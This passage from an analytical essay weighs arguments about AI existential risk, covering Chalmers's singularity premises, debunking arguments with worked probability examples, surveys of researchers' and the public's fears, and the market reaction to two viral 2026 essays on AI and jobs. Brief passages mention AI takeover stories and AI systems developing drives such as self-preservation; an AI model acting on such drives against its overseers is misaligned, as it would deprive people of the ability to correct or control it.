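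The second premise is that AI better than any person will follow soon after. This depends on how people make the first human-level AI, because some methods can't easily be improved. Sex, for instance, reliably produces human-level intelligence, but people can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. Machine learning looks much easier to improve. Alexander updates this premise in his letter to Pinker, arguing that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He says progress will level off someday, but nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

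Chalmers thinks opponents would do best to challenge the last premise, that AI better than people will lead to superintelligence. That premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if intelligence had an upper limit not far above ours, if each improvement were smaller than the last, or if more intelligent systems were not better designers.

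An opponent can also reject the idea of intelligence that all three premises use. In a talk that Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarizes, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and that even Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. Pinker has a similar objection. But Chalmers shows that the argument can do without general intelligence. It needs one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as scientific research, that rises with it. Chalmers admits that this link is not guaranteed, and that it is more plausible for science than for happiness. Cegłowski's example is relevant to this link because a takeover story needs the ability to outmanoeuvre people to rise with the ability to program. Someone could accept an explosion in programming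 ability and still doubt that this would happen.

A reader can follow this dispute without knowing who Chalmers is or what he reads. A journal symposium published twenty-six commentaries on his paper, and he concentrated in his reply on those that engaged with it in detail, which is the kind of criticism defenders are asking for. However, the paper's argument extends only to superintelligence, so it doesn't cover a takeover story's further claims about the system's goals and power.

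### Replies to the religious comparison

Defenders can accept that AI stories resemble religious ones. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, finds even more parallels than most critics do. *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* points out that medieval theologians distinguished what God could do from what God had chosen to do, and worried about a being with unlimited power that owed nothing to human ideas of goodness. Moynihan thinks this closely resembles the modern distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. He still says that the risks from AI are "very real".

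To explain how both can be true, he turns to a German dispute about the idea of progress. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that progress was only the Christian hope of salvation in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg answered in 1964 that people came to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, which left them free to see history as something they made themselves. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer about where history was going, and they supplied one by stretching the reasonable idea that knowledge accumulates.

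Moynihan suspects that something similar has happened with AI. The fear of extinction may be sound, but the hope that a well-aligned AI will provide a final, perfect answer to all our problems seems to go too far.

 

The same charge is also easy to make against almost anyone. Opponents of climate policy call climate scientists fanatics, and The Immanent Frame treats Marc Andreessen's manifesto in favor of AI as a creed. Andreessen says there is nothing to fear, while Yudkowsky says that everyone will die. One of them must be right about whether AI is dangerous at all, so a rule that rejected every view with a religious tone would reject a true one. Brennan does not object to the label. If working together for a better world is enough to make a community a religion, she writes, "I'm all for religion". Her reply addresses the religious label as applied to a community, but not the charge of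 prophesying.

The student essay *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues more cautiously, with 95 percent confidence, that the religious parallels should lower the credibility of AI predictions "at least to some degree", but leaves open how much. In the online discussion *The AI Messiah*, one defender partly agrees, because false arguments often sound convincing, so a non-expert who finds an argument convincing has learned little about whether it is true. But the defender adds that a person who always deferred to superficially similar believers would have to think there was a one-in-three chance of being asleep right now, and a 31.1 percent chance that Christianity was the correct religion.

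### Debunking arguments

The critics' better argument is about whether people have good reason to hold a belief. Someone making a debunking argument claims that a belief is unsupported because its causes would have produced it whether or not it was true. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives the example of a book about events on a distant planet. You believe the book, then learn that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any such planet. The events could still have happened, by enormous coincidence, but you no longer have a reason to think so.

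Such an argument needs two premises. The first is that the facts play no part in explaining the belief, and the second is that a person who learns this should stop relying on it. Boudry takes a phrase from the philosopher Guy Kahane and says that such a belief comes from an "off-track process". His example is the Ouija board, on which a cup seems to spell out messages from the dead. Psychologists found that the participants push the cup with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. This doesn't prove that there are no ghosts, but it takes away the reason for believing in them. Boudry concludes that a belief's origins are irrelevant only when there is very strong independent evidence for it, as there is that smoking causes cancer.

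Even Yudkowsky, a leading defender of the case for AI risk, accepts most of this. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), he says that a belief's origins matter when clear evidence is missing, and that the fallacy is to treat them as settling the issue when the other side has offered further reasons.

Showing that a belief is false takes much more. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, distinguishes unreliable sources from anti-reliable ones, which are wrong more often than right. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unreliable but right half the time. A critic can infer that a belief is false from its source only if the source is anti-reliable, and such sources are rare.

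### How much a belief is worth

Suppose that, before hearing what anybody else thinks, you give some claim about AI a 10 percent chance of being true. You then learn that a certain group believes it. The members have strong motives, so they would believe it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. The claim is true in 100 of them, and the group believes it in 90 of those. It is false in 900, and the group believes it in 720. The chance that the claim is true, given that the group believes it, is

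90 / (90 + 720) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. The group's belief has raised the figure by one point.

Now suppose that independent observers believe it instead, and that they would do so with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. They believe it in 60 of the true worlds and 180 of the false ones, so the chance is

60 / (60 + 180) = 0.25.

These observers are less likely than the group to believe a true claim, but their belief is much stronger evidence because it depends on the facts. A second observer who reached the same view independently would raise the figure to 50 percent, while one who copied the first would leave it unchanged.

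If a critic showed that the group would have believed the claim with probability 0.8 whether or not it was true, the figure would go back to 10 percent, not to zero. Debunking removes the weight of the group's testimony and leaves the other evidence, including whatever you think of Chalmers's premises. If that evidence is weak, the figure should be low for that reason, not because the group's belief was debunked.

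### Which criticisms meet the condition

A critic can check whether people who lack the supposed cause of the belief also hold it, and whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes. A direct test is impossible because it would require rerunning history in a world where AI is harmless to see who still fears it.

The religious explanation meets the condition for Moravec and Kurzweil's promise to bring back the dead, because they could have made that promise no matter what computers turned out to do. It doesn't meet the condition for Good's argument, which a person could reach by thinking about machines.

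Commercial interest gives companies a reason to make many sales claims whether or not they are true. A company that sells AI to offices has a reason to say its AI can do office work even if it can't, so Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs is weak evidence for anyone who has only his word for it. His fear of superintelligence is harder to explain by commercial interest because, as Alexander showed, he had it before he had a company.

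The social explanation is strongest against treating the number of people who fear AI as evidence, because people who learned that fear from the same few blogs are not independent witnesses. Yudkowsky, who wrote many of those posts, advises people to be extremely suspicious if they still believe the early suggestions of a source they later rejected. His own belief in superintelligence falls under this rule. In 1996, according to Chalmers, he predicted a singularity by 2021 by extrapolating the speed of computers, in an essay he has since marked "obsolete". He rejected the essay's reasoning and its optimism but kept the belief in superintelligence. He may have found better reasons for it, but his conviction can't count as a reaction to modern AI, because it came first. Hinton and Bengio are better witnesses on this point. They began their public warnings in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared,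 as one would expect if their belief responded to evidence, though a critic might add that the timing also fits a response to publicity.

Psychological explanations meet the condition for some readers, though perhaps not for forecasters. Vivid details can persuade people whether or not a scenario's outline is true, so the fact that *AI 2027* persuaded many people is weak evidence for its scenario.

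Most of the complaint about task lists is a claim that a premise is false, not a debunking argument. The exception is Coelli and Borland's suspicion that technologists expect technology to have large effects in any case. They then looked at the employment figures, as a debunker should.

### When to ask about motives

If listeners can check a public argument, its author's motives matter little. Yudkowsky says technical arguments take priority, but people should distrust speakers with bad motives "if they cannot present arguments independent of their own authority". This exception applies to much of what the public hears about AI.

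In his resignation letter, for example, Jacob Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Most readers can't check this testimony about what insiders think, or inspect the models themselves. They have to decide whether to trust him, so it is reasonable to ask who his friends are and what he gained, although he in fact lost money.

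Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that the history of the rationalist community matters because its alumni are now asking for public trust. According to a Chinese translation of the essay, Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), Duncan accepts that Coxon's warning may be sincere, but objects that the people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate belong to the same circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. Duncan wants compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside oversight. These proposals are good because they would help whether or not the insiders are honest. Other parts of the essay are less useful for this purpose, such as its description of a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which a 28-person choir sang to nearly five hundred people about humanity's possible extinction. It is hard to see how the ceremony could change the result of a safety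 test in the way that a friendship between an evaluator and a developer could.

Motives can also matter when the argument is public. One reader of *The Genetic Fallacy* imagined a drug company's scientist who works honestly to show that a drug doesn't cause a particular side effect, and so doesn't spend time looking for others. Every step of the published study could be correct, and an outsider who checked them all still wouldn't learn of any other side effects. Similarly, a reader can check each premise in a case for or against AI risk and still not know which objections its author never considered. The way to find those objections is to hear from people with different motives.

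Defenders also invite questions about motive when they cite the number of worried experts, as Alexander did with the survey of researchers. They are inferring that a belief is true from the fact that experts hold it. Klement points out that anyone may answer such an argument by offering a better explanation of why the belief exists. A defender can't use the experts' opinions as evidence and then call it a fallacy to ask where those opinions came from.

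### The same test for sceptics

Debunking arguments tend to extend beyond their intended targets. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, warns that philosophers who use evolution to undermine some moral beliefs face a broader version of the argument that targets all moral beliefs. Critics of AI stories have a similar problem, because a lack of worry about AI also has causes, and not only psychological ones.

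In the table, the sceptics with a stake are as attached to their view as the committed believers are to theirs. The independent observers are the same as before.

| Who speaks | What they think of the claim | Chance they would think so if it is true | Chance if it is false | The 10 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed believers | True | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Independent observers | True | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
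| Sceptics with a stake | False | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Independent observers | False | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5% |

Elon Musk, who according to Huxiu was building his own frontier laboratory, dismissed Coxon's warning as a psy-op. Someone in his position would have reason to say this whether or not the warning was sound, so it should persuade a listener about as little as an Anthropic advertisement. The same goes for a radiologist who says that no machine can replace radiologists, or an investor who says that regulation is the only real danger.

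A sceptic can also have a reputation at stake. If Alexander is right that Pinker has doubted AI progress at every stage since 2019, Pinker's doubts in 2026 are weak evidence about AI in 2026, because he would have had them whether or not AI had improved. But his record of doubt does not make his arguments about the nature of intelligence any better or worse.

Universities' long neglect of the singularity is also poor evidence that it won't happen. In 2010 Chalmers noted that academics had mostly ignored the idea since Good's paper, and suggested that its speculative nature put them off. People who avoid a subject because it sounds like science fiction will avoid it whether or not its predictions are correct.

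## Who holds these beliefs, according to surveys

Pollsters now regularly ask about the singularity, and their results can test the claim that fear of superintelligence is confined to a small circle of affluent white men. If the claim is right, the fear should be common in that circle but rare among women, poorer people and people outside the West.

### The organized communities

Members of the movements around AI risk look much as the critics describe them. In the effective altruists' community survey of 2020, 71 percent of respondents were men, 76 percent were white and 82 percent were under 35. In LessWrong's surveys in the early 2010s, over four-fifths of respondents were men. People chose whether to respond, so the figures probably describe the keenest members best.

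However, members of such a community don't always accept its best-known story. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong partly to get people to think clearly about AI, but when a 2012 survey asked members to pick the disaster most likely to kill most of humanity, more of them chose an engineered pandemic than AI.

People in these circles often state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The most prominent figures tend to give high estimates. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and thinkers in the field was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found a safety nonprofit, has said the chance of doom is about 50 percent once AI reaches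 human level.

### AI researchers

Most of the evidence about researchers comes from AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of its survey. The team invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offering $50 for taking part, and 2,778 responded.

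The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and one in ten gave at least 25 percent. The typical researcher therefore thinks extinction is much less likely than Kokotajlo does, but doesn't consider it "preposterous", as Pinker does. About 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

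| Respondents in the 2023 round | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|
| Working in academia | 5% |
| Working in industry | 5% |
| First degree in North America | 5% |
| First degree in Europe | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% |
| Had thought "little" or "very little" about the subject | 5% |
| Had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it | 9% |

Industry researchers, who have more reason to promote the technology, gave the same median as academics. People who studied in Asia gave a higher figure, which counts against the idea that the fear is uniquely Western, though many of them may since have moved to America or Europe. They also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

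Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between people who had thought about the subject a lot and people who hadn't is hard to interpret. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also think about it more.

The 2024 round, which Alexander cited in his reply to the critics, had 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Over half gave extinction or something similar at least a 10 percent chance, up only a little from 2023, when the share was between 41 and 51 percent, depending on the wording. Alexander adds that 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 70 percent.

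Researchers' views on speed may have changed more. In 2023, 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

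### Response bias

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the 2023 survey and connects it with effective altruism. The connection is real, since Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the survey. Only 15 percent of the people contacted replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried researchers are overall.

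In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this bias is probably small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know they would be asked about extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10 percent said they had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had hardly thought about such machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else.

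It is possible to work out how strong the bias would have to be. Suppose that a share w of all researchers would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and that these researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others. Among the people who replied, the share was 57.8 percent, so

2w / (2w + (1 − w)) = 0.578,

which makes w about 41 percent. That is lower than 57.8 percent, but it is still a lot of researchers. For the true share to be only 10 percent, worried researchers would have to have been about twelve times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe when the invitation didn't mention the danger.

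Grace also found that some groups were less likely to reply. Women replied at 66 percent of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia replied at 84 percent of the overall rate and were more worried than average. These two biases push the results in opposite directions.

A bigger problem is that it is unclear what people mean by 5 percent. Someone who has never considered the question might write it as a polite way to say "probably not". Grace replies that a person who thought the chance was one in a million would have written 0 or 1. But in another study, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI researchers are probably better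 with numbers than the average graduate, but I still would not put much weight on the difference between 5 percent and 1 percent. Grace also says that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

### How wording changes the answer

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some respondents a version of the question about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so these respondents should have given lower estimates than those asked the general question. Their estimates were higher, with a median of 10 percent rather than 5 and a mean of 19 percent rather than 16. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, since random assignment should have produced two groups with similar views. Part of the gap in the medians may come from people's habit of rounding to 5 or 10.

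Wording mattered even more for the end-of-work story. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are almost 70 years apart. People asked about occupations may think of an actual surgeon or truck driver and remember parts of the job that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind. People can therefore cite the same survey to show either that experts expect the end of work soon or that they expect it in the next century.

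Researchers describe very different fears when the question is open-ended. Karanam and other researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3 percent named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and the share was the same in universities and companies. More named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent). More researchers also mentioned the control or alignment of future AI than existential risk, though many people would count control and alignment as part of the same worry.

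The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and still be more worried about fake videos, which already exist. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of those asked thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Critics tend to cite how few researchers mention extinction when asked the open question, while defenders tend to cite how few rule it out when asked how probable it is.

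### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, with training or experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw it as an agent that may develop its own drives, such as self-preservation.

Field also asked how familiar participants were with AI safety concepts. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek power, or had heard only the name. A third said the same about the alignment problem. The participants who were least worried about AI were also the least familiar with these concepts.

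Field thinks that many experts are unworried about AI risk because they haven't encountered the arguments for it, and that the remedy is to explain the concepts better. If that is right, sceptical experts' opinions are weaker evidence against the risk, since many of these experts haven't considered the arguments.

On the other reading, people who already fear AI seek out others who do and learn their vocabulary. Yudkowsky invented one of the terms on the test, "coherent extrapolated volition", so knowing it may mainly show that a person has spent time around his community. Similarly, philosophers of religion are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, but few people conclude that this is because the others haven't heard of the arguments.

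Field's results also allow the opposite explanation. The most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could say they are worried because they don't understand the technology. Both explanations rely on a correlation in a small sample that included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge to which Field also belonged. A better study would find out what researchers believed before they learned the terms.

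The two clusters also overlap more than they seem to. In the same survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, though this position rarely appears in public debate.

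### The general public

In October 2025, 53 percent of American adults polled by YouGov for Yahoo News said that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports these figures, which come from a sample of 1,770 adults.

It is unclear how strongly people hold this belief. "Somewhat likely" doesn't specify a probability, so someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent might choose it. Far fewer Americans told Billet and colleagues that the world would end in their lifetime, so many of the 53 percent either expect AI to destroy humanity much later or didn't take the question very seriously. In the same YouGov poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

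*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. His end-of-work story is about his own job, whereas Amodei's is about office jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans worry about jobs and want to slow AI down, but don't want to stop it.

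The public is more worried than the experts but expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts of when AI will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Many people therefore seem to accept the ending of the takeover story but not the rapid progress that leads to it in *AI 2027*.

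### Women, poorer people and people outside the West

Surveys mostly don't find less fear of AI among women than among men, as they should if the fear belonged to affluent white men. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found the same majority for binding oversight of AI among men and women, in every age group and in both parties, and 86 percent support for a guaranteed off switch. The institute campaigns for regulation, and people can want an off switch for many reasons, but other polls have found a similar pattern. Among AI experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center in 2024, 63 percent of the men but only 36 percent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

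One result in the critics' favor is that women in the AI Impacts survey expected less extreme outcomes. But they were also less likely to expect a utopia, so they may just have been more moderate.

Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries is the best guide to how concern about AI varies with education and nationality. In many of the countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned. This is the opposite of what one would expect if AI worried mainly the well-off, though education is only a rough substitute for income. Concern also varied widely between countries. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. These figures fit the idea of a Western fear better than the researchers' answers do, but South Korea is a rich country, so poverty can't explain its lower level of concern.

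The findings on religion also don't fit the critics' account well, since the religious groups in Billet and colleagues' study felt that the end of the world was closer but have little in common with LessWrong.

None of these results quite refutes Crawford's suggestion that affluent white men fear superintelligence because they have little else to fear. Pew asked about concern in general, so a woman who is very worried about AI may be thinking of a biased hiring program. Testing Crawford's idea would require asking the same people to rank extinction against discrimination, surveillance and losing their jobs. The polls are evidence against the simpler claim that only people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky take extinction seriously.

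### Tellers and audiences

Fifty-three percent of American adults is about 140 million people, while the effective altruists' surveys attract a few thousand respondents. The best-known tellers of the takeover story do come from a narrow group, as the critics say, but its audience is broader and includes some powerful people. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals surveyed, including retired generals and admirals, put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute supported that survey.

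Polls taken on a single date can't show where people got their fear of AI. A critic could argue that they learned it from the people who tell these stories, and some may have. But *The Terminator* came out in 1984, long before LessWrong existed, and many more people have seen it than have read Yudkowsky.

The people who tell these stories differ from other researchers mainly in how sure they are, and selection alone could produce much of that difference. In the 2023 survey, one researcher in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25 percent chance. Suppose these researchers are ten times as likely as the others to write a book or a scenario about the danger. This seems plausible, since someone who puts the risk at 2 percent has less reason to spend a year writing about it. In a group of 100 researchers, the 10 very worried ones would then write 100 books for every 90 written by the rest,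 so a tenth of the field would write more than half of the books, even if every author reported their beliefs honestly.

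## What the stories do to readers, markets and politics

Polls show how many people fear AI, but not how any one story affected its readers. The effects of two stories about the end of work, both from February 2026, are easier to study. One was a personal essay and the other a fictional report for investors, and each attracted about 20 million views within a day. Many people blamed the fictional report for a fall in the stock market.

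### Shumer's warning

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, the start-up that makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite. He published an essay of about 5,000 words on X called "Something Big Is Happening". In the shorter version in Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he asks readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. Shumer thinks AI is now at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

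He says that he has almost no influence over AI, which is being shaped by a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies. His main evidence is his own job: he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and returns to find that the AI has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through the buttons and fixed the problems it found. He says that people in technology are "not making predictions" but reporting what has already happened to them. He also mentions a managing partner at a law firm who spends hours a day using AI, Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs, and a week in which software companies lost $1 trillion in market value. According to a summary of *Something Big Is Happening*, the longer version adds measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is increasing.

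This is good evidence about programming, but Shumer's conclusion covers law, medicine, accounting and everything else people do on a screen. Nobody can test a legal strategy the way an AI can test an app, by clicking its buttons. The $1 trillion is even weaker evidence. It shows that investors feared AI, and Shumer uses their fear as a reason for everyone else to be afraid.

The essay had more than 20 million views after a day and 65 million after two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. About a week after publication, Lanos, in *Something Big Is Happening*, put the figure at more than 80 million downloads, though he probably meant views. X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, so many fewer people will have read the essay's 5,000 words.

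Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, explained the success of Shumer's essay by saying that messages of fear spread quickly and that an essay opening with a deadly pandemic was bound to frighten people. Both hold positions at the Abundance Institute and want fewer restrictions on AI, so they have their own reasons to dislike alarm. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, liked the essay and thought it worked because ordinary readers could digest it, unlike Amodei's long January essay. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked Shumer's claims one by one and found almost nothing false, but thought Shumer had removed the context and that the result read like a pitch. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, called the comparison with February 2020 "fundamentally wrong".

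Siegler's comparison slightly weakens the explanation based on fear, because Amodei's essay was also about the dangers of AI. The charge that Shumer was selling something is partly fair. He tells readers to pay $20 a month for a good AI model and to follow him on X for advice on which one to choose, but the models he recommends are other companies' products.

Another possible reason is that Shumer gives his readers something to do. He advises them to spend an hour a day experimenting with AI, save money and send the essay to somebody they care about. Billet's research suggested that people cope better with the thought of a coming upheaval if they have a part to play in it. None of the critics tested their explanations. Doing so would require comparing Shumer's essay with an equally clear and practical one that wasn't frightening.

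### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday, February 22, a small investment research firm called Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic disaster. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with Alap Shah. Van Geelen is a former Los Angeles paramedic who writes the most popular finance newsletter on Substack. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

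In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and make record profits. The workers then have less to spend, so other companies lose sales, protect their profits by buying more AI, and lay off more people. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* that Van Geelen and Shah call this a loop with "no natural brake". They call the extra output "ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but machines don't buy consumer goods.

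In the story, AI agents also ruin businesses that depend on customers being too busy to compare prices. An agent can check twenty delivery apps, or find a way around the 2 to 3 percent fee on a card payment. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent, the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from its peak, and people with excellent credit can no longer pay their mortgages.

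The post that launched the memo had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Economists began attacking the memo almost at once. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called it "an interesting piece of science fiction" and said it violated some basic economic accounting, according to Claims Journal (2026). Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank criticized its "vibes to substance ratio".

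The fullest reply was Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year and that the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power, and its price would rise with demand until employing some people cost less than using AI.

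Flight's accounting objection, probably the one Yared had in mind, is that everything an economy produces must have a buyer. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, of which households buy $70 and businesses, the government and foreigners buy the other $30. If AI raises output to $105 while households cut their purchases to $60, the others must buy $45. So output can't keep rising while total spending collapses.

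This is a good objection to ghost GDP, but it doesn't rule out a recession. Statisticians count unsold goods as business investment, so the accounts balance even when goods pile up. Companies would then cut production, and output and spending would fall together. Flight accepts that a lasting slump is possible in principle, but thinks it would require rapid adoption, almost total replacement of workers, plentiful computing power, little new investment and no help from the government. It is hard to believe that a government would do nothing at 10 percent unemployment. His figures on jobs are less decisive, because they describe February 2026 and the memo is about the following two years.

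The economist Paul Krugman found only one way for AI to cause a recession. The people and companies it harmed would have to be so deeply in debt that they cut their spending by more than those who gained from AI raised theirs. Krugman saw no evidence of this, but the memo describes a debt crisis in mortgages and in loans to software companies, so that part of its story most needs checking.

A milder version of the scenario has a historical precedent. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period economists call the Engels' pause. Workers could therefore do badly for decades without any collapse in total spending. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this precedent during the argument about the memo.

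Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, raised a different objection, according to CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*. He argued that AI as capable as the memo imagines would probably lead to superintelligence, which would make unemployment one of the smaller problems. An end-of-work story that assumes AI this capable therefore needs an explanation of why an intelligence explosion doesn't happen.

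### How much of the fall was due to the memo

On Monday, February 23, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent, the Nasdaq composite 1.1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 percent, or 821 points. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

President Trump had also raised his new tariffs from 10 to 15 percent over the weekend, and Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws in software. The Associated Press's market report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), attributes the fall to tariffs and fear of AI competition and doesn't mention Citrini. Reporters also gave different explanations for the same share price.

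| What fell | Fall | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | The memo |
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's coding tools, or the memo |
| CrowdStrike (computer security) | 9.8% | Anthropic's security tool, or the memo |
| KKR (private investments) | 8.2% during the day | A rival fund limiting withdrawals, and worries about software companies |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Snow |

The explanation for American Express and the account of Anthropic's effect on IBM come from Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). The explanation for KKR comes from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026) lists IBM and CrowdStrike among the companies that fell because the memo named them.

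The timing doesn't show whether the memo caused the selling, either. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, noticed at the time that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged on Monday and briefly rose, though the memo had been public since Sunday. Professional investors may have needed the morning to read its 7,000 words, or something else may have started the selling. Fear of AI had also caused a larger fall before the memo came out. On February 12 the S&P 500 lost 1.6 percent as investors sold companies that AI might hurt, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*.

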